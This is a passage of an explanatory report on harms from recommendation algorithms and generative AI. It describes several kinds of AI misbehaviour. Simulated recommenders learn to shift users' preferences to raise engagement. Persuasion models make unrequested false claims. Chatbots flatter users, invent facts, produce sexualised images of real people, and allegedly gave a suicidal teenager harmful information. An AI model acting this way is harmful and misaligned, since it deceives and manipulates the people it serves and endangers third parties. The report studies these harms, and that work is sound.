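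Gauthier's team found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had already found, so the algorithm continued to influence their feed after they turned it off.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, but the study does not show that anyone at X intended this difference. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. The algorithm may favour such posts because they draw more of the reactions it predicts. The study also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they used their assigned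 feed, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways that the researchers could not measure.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one part of X's feed and left the rest of the ranking in place. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. The software classed a political post as hostile if it had at least four of these signs. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

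The extension moved hostile posts down one group's feed, so the group saw 91% fewer of them. The group's warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people whose feed had not changed. In a separate experiment, the extension inserted extra hostile posts, and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growth in partisan animosity in the United States. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The group that saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither experiment measurably affected how much people used X.

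The results conflict less than they first seem to:

| Change to the feed | Opinions on policy and news | Feelings about the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: algorithm turned off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023: algorithm turned off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023: algorithm turned on | Shift to the right | No detectable change |
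| X, 2024: hostile posts moved down | Not measured | Slightly warmer |
| X, 2024: extra hostile posts inserted | Not measured | Slightly colder |

The two experiments that turned an algorithm off had consistent results, and lasting changes in whom people follow can explain both. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that feelings about parties change less easily than opinions on current events, so a few weeks on a different feed may not change them. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed had less incivility but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi's team changed only the posts they expected to matter most. The platforms also differed, since X was unusually political and its algorithm favoured one side.

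All these experiments are also limited because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If politicians and journalists write angrier posts because the algorithm shows such posts to more people, users with a chronological feed see those posts too, and comparing the two feeds would understate the algorithm's effect.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

Facebook's researchers reported signs of this. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents on the change and published their findings in 2021. Under the new formula, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30.

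People write long comments when they are furious as well as when they are moved. According to the documents, political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards negative messages. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its posts to 80%. The parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own tone, and there was no comparison group. Still, Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously and warned in internal memos of unhealthy side effects on politics and news.

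Facebook later weakened the effect for political and health posts. The *Journal* reported that Zuckerberg resisted applying some of the fixes more widely because he feared losing engagement. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero, three years after making each emoji reaction worth five likes.

The documents contain no sign that anyone at Facebook set out to make politics angrier, and the stated purpose was close to the opposite. The effect was unintended in 2018, but once managers had read the memos and weighed the fixes against engagement, they were choosing to tolerate at least part of it.

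X offers a much clearer case of human direction. In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Musk was annoyed because a Super Bowl tweet by President Biden had drawn more views than his own. According to their sources, about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and the company then multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Musk dismissed such reports as false. Milli and colleagues were collecting their data in the same weeks and found that his account was by far the most amplified in their sample. This fits the report but does not prove it, since an algorithm that predicts engagement might also favour the platform's most talked-about user.

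If Platformer's account is right, a person chose the result and staff wrote a rule to produce it. No learned preference was involved.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation about a social media feed concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where for most users Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective.

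The mission asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar. Without such data, nobody can say how many people saw anti-Rohingya posts because of ranking and how many because they followed the accounts that posted them. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further and concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. Part of its evidence is an internal document about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, which got more than 70% of its views from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after another video. The document dates from after the 2017 violence, so it shows that the system could spread such material but not how much it had done so earlier. Facebook's 2018 weights also came too late to have contributed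 to that violence.

People plainly directed much of the harm in Myanmar. Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that the country's military had as many as 700 people working on a covert propaganda operation, which used fake pages about pop stars and other entertainment to reach an audience. The role of the platform's ranking is still disputed.

This dispute is central to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Nexus* (2024). Harari accepts that human extremists wrote the hateful posts, but he argues that Facebook's algorithms made their own decisions to promote them, because executives had told the system only to increase engagement. Through trial and error on millions of users, the system learned that outrage increased engagement. Harari writes that it could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead, which makes it more like a newspaper editor than a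 printing press. He sees Myanmar as an early example of a machine contributing to a historical disaster through decisions that no human made.

Facebook's staff did not have to write a rule in favour of hate, because the ranking model learned from training which posts drew reactions. The model only estimated the chance of a click or a comment, and did not consider what a post might lead to, as an editor can. Hateful posts outranked sermons only because of what people clicked on and what Facebook had decided to count. With a different goal, the same kind of model would have ranked posts differently.

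Facebook was also warned about the danger. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in 2018 that David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, had told staff at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 that the platform could play the role that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Stecklow also reported that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts at the start of 2015. Staff could have hired more reviewers or stopped recommending posts in a language they could barely moderate, and Facebook conceded in November 2018 that it had not done enough. Harari's account explains how the amplification could begin without an order, but not why people let it continue for years.

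### Young people's mental health

Claims about harm to teenagers usually concern social media as a whole, so the evidence often can't separate the effects of ranking from those of messages, photographs and comparisons with friends. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s, especially among girls. In a review of the book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for such large effects and had found either small ones or none. She added that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more, or use it differently, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm.

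Part of the disagreement is about what to average. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, focusing on social media and girls, and found correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain about 4% of the variation. Averaging across all "screen time" can hide a problem with one kind of use, so looking at social media and girls separately seems better. Neither analysis shows cause and effect.

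Experiments and natural experiments provide better evidence of causation. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and the researchers suspected that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The study is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, but it is poor evidence that ranking does, because Facebook did not introduce its news feed until September 2006.

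Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid adults to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. People's emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.041 without Instagram, and the Instagram benefit seemed to come mostly from women under 25. Again, participants left the whole platform. Gauthier and colleagues changed only the ranking on X and found no significant effect on well-being, but their participants were adults averaging about 50 years old.

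The clearest evidence about selection comes from an individual case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide. At the 2022 inquest, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He also found that the platforms' algorithms had produced binges of this material, some of which she had not requested. An average across thousands of teenagers could easily miss this kind of harm, because a feed may be dangerous to a teenager who is already ill even if it has little effect on most others.

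No one at the platforms chose to send self-harm material to Molly Russell, but operators knew something about the wider risk. In internal slides published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, Instagram reported that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls who already had them. Meta replied that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. These were the girls' own impressions, so they can't establish whether Instagram helped or harmed them. But they show that the company was looking into the question well before juries in the 2026 addiction cases considered what it should have done.

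### How a ranker can gain by changing its users

So far the ranker has taken people's tastes as it finds them. Some researchers worry that it could also learn to change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and the features of a post as another, x. The engagement value of the post for that person is

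value = u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

A ranker can raise this value by finding a post that suits the person better, which changes x. If posts also influence preferences, it can raise the value of later posts by moving u towards something that is easier to satisfy. Changing preferences doesn't help a system trained only to get the next click. It becomes useful when the operator trains the system to maximize engagement over weeks or months, typically with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation.

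In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender system on five simulated users, who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing this user 30 left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. But the simulation also had a rule that articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to up to 75%.

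Suppose for simplicity that ten right-wing articles are enough to reach that limit. The system then gets about 1 click from those ten and 15 from the 20 left-wing articles that follow, or 16 in all. In the simulation, the system learned a plan of this kind. It first worked out which side a user was on and then, unless the user was a centrist, showed mostly articles from the other side before collecting the extra clicks.

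They call this "user tampering" and offer a precise test for it. The test compares the recommendations a system has learned to make with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting its influence. Researchers can build both worlds in a simulation, but they would have only one of them on a real platform, so the test is hard to apply there.

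Carroll and colleagues simulated a larger group of people whose preferences could drift in many directions. They scored each ranker by the engagement it produced and by how much people would have valued the same posts had their preferences not changed.

| Ranker in Carroll's simulation | Engagement | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximizes engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 |
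| Maximizes engagement over time, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The ranker that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but with posts that its users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted ranker also shifted people's preferences somewhat. A penalty on such shifts depends on a judgement about which changes are acceptable. The researchers roughly approximated natural change using people's initial preferences and those they would develop while watching a random feed. The penalty could also keep someone from acquiring a new interest they would have been glad to have.

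In both simulations, the researchers chose conditions under which manipulation would be rewarded. Carroll's team acknowledges this and adds that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The simulations show that a system can learn to change people without being told to, but they can't show that YouTube or Facebook has done it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. Among users in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Their engagement was still higher weeks after the boost ended.

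Luo and colleagues think the ranker had learned of an existing taste for celebrity videos, not created a new one. It had rarely shown these viewers such videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the ranker went on recommending celebrities after the sleep reminders had stopped. The platform had accidentally trained its own algorithm in a way that increased the late-night viewing it wanted to reduce. But learning of a taste and creating one look much the same in a platform's logs, which record what people watched and not what they would have wanted if the ranker had never shown it to them.

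## Which harms come from people using generative AI on purpose?

A person who wants harmful material can get it by asking a generative model. The best counts are of sexual images, mainly because one chatbot publicly posted millions of them within days.

### The Grok images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X that anyone can address in public. In late December 2025, users could send it a photograph and a short instruction, and it would publicly post an edited version. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a newly released editing feature accepted prompts as simple as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes".

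Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

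The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, estimated how many of these images were sexual. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly over 11 days, and classified them with AI software and some manual review. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image stands for about 231 posted ones, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

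With a sample this large, the sampling error in the first total is only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

How the Center defined a sexualized image matters more than how it sampled. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. Musk's bikini picture would count. The Center did not look at the prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist. The estimate also leaves out images people made privately on Grok's app and website.

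Two other groups measured the same surge of images differently. The *New York Times* reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualised images of women. AI Forensics looked for people in "minimal attire" and published a follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
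|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | About 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 11 days from 29 December | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | About half |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | None given |

The three results are close enough to make the scale credible, but none gives the number of real people whom Grok undressed without their consent.

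On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In the same statement, X said it would block users from generating such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Afterwards the account largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

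AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the second announcement could take effect, so the payment rule, unannounced changes or fading interest probably caused it. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material, including full nudity. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X.

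### What the users, the model and the company each chose

The users picked the photographs and asked the model to remove the clothes, so this was directed harm. Some pictures are harder to classify. One showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. The Center didn't examine prompts, so its data can't show whether a user asked for the fluid or the model added it.

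Any intent to humiliate came from the users, but whether the model complied depended on its training and the filters around it. In February, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported a test by nine Reuters journalists, in which Grok at times still produced sexualised pictures after they had told it that the subjects did not consent. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests, according to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Refusal was therefore technically possible, and xAI had either not trained Grok to refuse reliably or not built filters that reliably blocked such requests.

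The company also decided where the pictures would appear. Grok posted them on a social network, where the woman in the picture and the people who knew her could see them, whereas an ordinary "nudifying" app gives its customer a file. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) later found that the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards.

It is less clear when staff knew about the images. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January a message on the Grok account had referred to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot writes that account's messages, so this one proves little about what staff knew, but by then the international press was covering the story. On 6 January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, posted that a surge of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history,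 without mentioning the images. Two or three days later X began charging for the feature, and nearly a week after that it announced a block for everyone. X left the tool running while users did obvious harm with it, though nothing in this record shows that anyone there wanted pictures of undressed children. Facebook's managers had similarly tolerated some of the effects of their 2018 weights.

Grok was also far from the only source. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan message board where people request sexual fakes and others make them, cites case studies suggesting that the targets are increasingly people the users know. Entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, fit that description. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) lists students in Tasmania, Texas and Illinois whose classmates appeared in fake nude pictures. Oliver Marsh of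 the research group AlgorithmWatch describes a post on X that invited readers to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes. He adds in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his group's research into the problem.

### Fraud with a cloned voice or face

The voice-cloning scam that Harris and Raskin described in 2023 now turns up in local news. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes several versions of it, along with fake celebrity endorsements:

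| Reported case | What the fraudsters faked | Sum reported |
|---|---|---|
| Man in Washington | His daughter's voice, for extortion | $13,000 |
| Resident of Indore, India | A relative's voice | About $2,000 |
| Woman in Guelph, Ontario | The YouTube star MrBeast, promoting cryptocurrency | $14,000 |
| Father in Somerset, England | The consumer champion Martin Lewis, promoting cryptocurrency | £140,000 |
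| Older person in Ontario | Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister | Nearly $1 million |

Companies lose more in a single case. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes.

These figures come from what particular victims reported, and Atherton warns that the number of cases in the database reflects what its editors researched, not how often such fraud happens. Most of his titles also say "reportedly" or "purportedly", which is justified because a frightened parent on the telephone can't tell whether software or an accomplice is imitating the voice.

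The reported losses also don't measure how much AI added to the harm. Telephone swindlers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice. Martin Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 because fraudsters were using his name and photograph, without deepfakes, in advertisements on the site. A deepfake video of Lewis presumably convinces some people who would have doubted a photograph. To find out how many, researchers would need to test both kinds of advertisement on similar audiences, because individual reports of losses don't show how people would have responded to the other kind.

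Deepfakes can now also respond to the victim in real time. Atherton lists an attempted fraud in which scammers used live deepfake video to impersonate Kaarel Kotkas, the head of Veriff, a company that sells identity checks. A live deepfake may still fool a victim who asks an unexpected question, which would expose a recording.

### Political fakes and their measured effects

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind it. He had hired Paul Carpenter, a magician, who told NBC News that the recording took less than 20 minutes to make and cost a dollar.

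Such fakes deceive people. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger showed Americans made-up scandals about a politician, and nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it. But people believed the same scandals about as often when they came as a text headline or an audio clip, which are cheaper to make.

Written propaganda gave a similar result. Goldstein and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), took articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same themes. Only 24% of people who read no article agreed with the articles' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. An early language model could nearly match professional propagandists with much less labour.

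Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found no sign that AI fakes had changed the results of the British, French or European elections of 2024, though many people had expected them to disrupt that year's elections. He counted 16 that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the French and European ones. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated around that year's major elections. This is the company's own figure, and it excludes fakes that the fact-checkers missed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half had no deceptive purpose. Some were satire, and some came from campaigns that used AI openly. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

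Image and video generators have improved a lot since 2024, so these results don't settle what will happen in later elections. Atherton lists a cluster of fakes from Kosovo's elections of 2025 and 2026. They include invented street interviews and airport scenes in which voters returning from abroad appear to support Albin Kurti in some videos and oppose him in others. He found so many partly because he went looking for them, and his list doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

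### AI against expert persuaders

Unlike a fake recording, which carries one fixed message, a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much difference that makes in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human persuader, an AI persuader or, for comparison, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic, and didn't say whether the partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

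Most groups of human persuaders had a strong reason to try hard, because the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They also chose the policies they expected to argue best.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
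| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Next, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, 4.1 points less than the AI did in the same experiment. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

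Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked better. It had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making false ones. The experiment establishes that length and speed matter. The number of claims is a plausible explanation for the effect, but a less certain one, because longer, faster replies differ in other ways too.

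In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

In every case people set the goal and the models chose the particular claims. The researchers assigned the side to argue and told the models to persuade with information, and in the last experiment with facts about what a donation achieves. Since the researchers had asked for information, the false claims were unrequested, even though people had directed the persuasion. A campaign that used such a system could get false claims it had not asked for and might not notice.

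When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants were also paid and talked to strangers by text. Voters who are free to leave may not talk to a political chatbot for 14 minutes, and a trusted friend may be more persuasive than either a debater or a model.

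### Is making the material the hard part?

Generative AI reduces the skill, time and money that a wrongdoer needs. On the 4chan board, people who can't make a fake ask someone who can, whereas a Grok user only had to type a sentence. The Center estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute. Wrongdoers can also tailor the material to its target. For example, a fraudster can copy the voice of a victim's daughter, and a chatbot can respond to an individual voter's doubts.

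In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that making misinformation cheaper to produce would matter much. The internet already has more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people see few of them. On this view, misinformation is limited mainly by distribution, because another million falsehoods would still have to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, noting that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is to those who see it.

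The Biden call supports this argument. The voice cost a dollar, but Kramer still needed a telephone company to carry it to thousands of homes. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, similarly argued that nudifying tools existed before Grok, but none had its distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. That is far fewer than Grok's millions of still pictures, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work to make.

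Yet how easily people can make the pictures also matters. Grok's output fell sharply after X began charging for the feature, although the social network was as large as before. Many users were evidently willing to make such a picture when it was free and took one sentence, but not when they had to pay.

The argument is weakest when the wrongdoer needs only a small audience. A fraudster with a cloned voice needs only one parent's phone number. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate already has the class group chat, where the picture can hurt her most. These people lacked only the voice or the picture, which generative AI now supplies. For someone who wants to sway an election, the hard part is still getting a message in front of enough voters for long enough.

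A company with a popular chatbot has less trouble finding an audience, because people come to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that the companies that run them can decide which positions their models will argue for. Such a company could therefore use its chatbot to persuade its own users.

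## Which harms come from generative AI doing what nobody asked?

In the persuasion experiments, the false claims were by-products of a task that people had set. Generative models also produce harmful by-products during ordinary work, such as compiling references or giving advice. The damage depends partly on how much a system does before a person looks at the result, which may be one wrong sentence from a chatbot or days of work by an agent.

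### Invented facts

A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains why these errors arise and persist.

Generative AI makes some false statements because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai's team calculates that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The team asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

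The errors persist because most tests of AI models reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

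p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 on average. The model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
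|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model answered slightly more questions correctly and would score higher on a test that counted only right answers, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Neither error rate applies to everyday use, because the questions are unusually hard and the models could not search the web.

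In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a test closer to everyday use. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information, in 20%. Web search hadn't solved the problem by then, though newer models may well do better.

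The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a welfare compliance system. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. The corrected version also dropped an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Deloitte refunded part of the fee. Nobody asked the model to make up references, but Deloitte's staff delivered them to a client without checking them.

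### Flattery

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them too readily, even when it invents nothing. Researchers call this sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

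The company's explanation, published in early May, resembles what happened with Facebook's 2018 weights. During training, software scores each answer by combining several signals, and the strongest signals have the most influence on the model. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The company concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

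Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Nobody had asked the model to flatter users, and OpenAI had instructed it not to in its published guidelines.

The bad update exaggerated a tendency that other models share. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did, including when the user described deception or something illegal. This is a relative difference, so if people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would affirm about 60. Some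 requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Even when the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher judges than friends, which would make the models look more sycophantic by comparison.

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants considered a dispute with another person, sometimes a real one from their own lives, and received advice from either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. After a single conversation, those who had been flattered were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many people went on to skip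 an apology they would otherwise have made.

As with ragebait, the behaviour that harms users also brings them back, so a company that judges its model by ratings and return visits will see an improvement.

### Vulnerable users

A model that agrees too readily is most dangerous to someone in a crisis. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and gradually began confiding in it about wanting to die. They allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to help with a farewell note and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

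These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply to the court, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and he had got around its safeguards. Both accounts could be largely accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous information in another. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes became less reliable in long conversations.

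Molly Russell's feed collected posts that other people had written. If the Raines' account is right, ChatGPT wrote the harmful replies itself, in response to what their son had just told it. His requests partly explain what he received. But a suicidal child's request harms the child who makes it, while a request for a fake nude harms someone else.

The best evidence on how common such conversations are comes from the companies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That was around 1.2 million of about 800 million weekly users. Such rare conversations are difficult to measure, because if the software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, false alarms would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. The estimate also counts what users wrote, not how ChatGPT replied,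 and many of them may have received a helpful answer.

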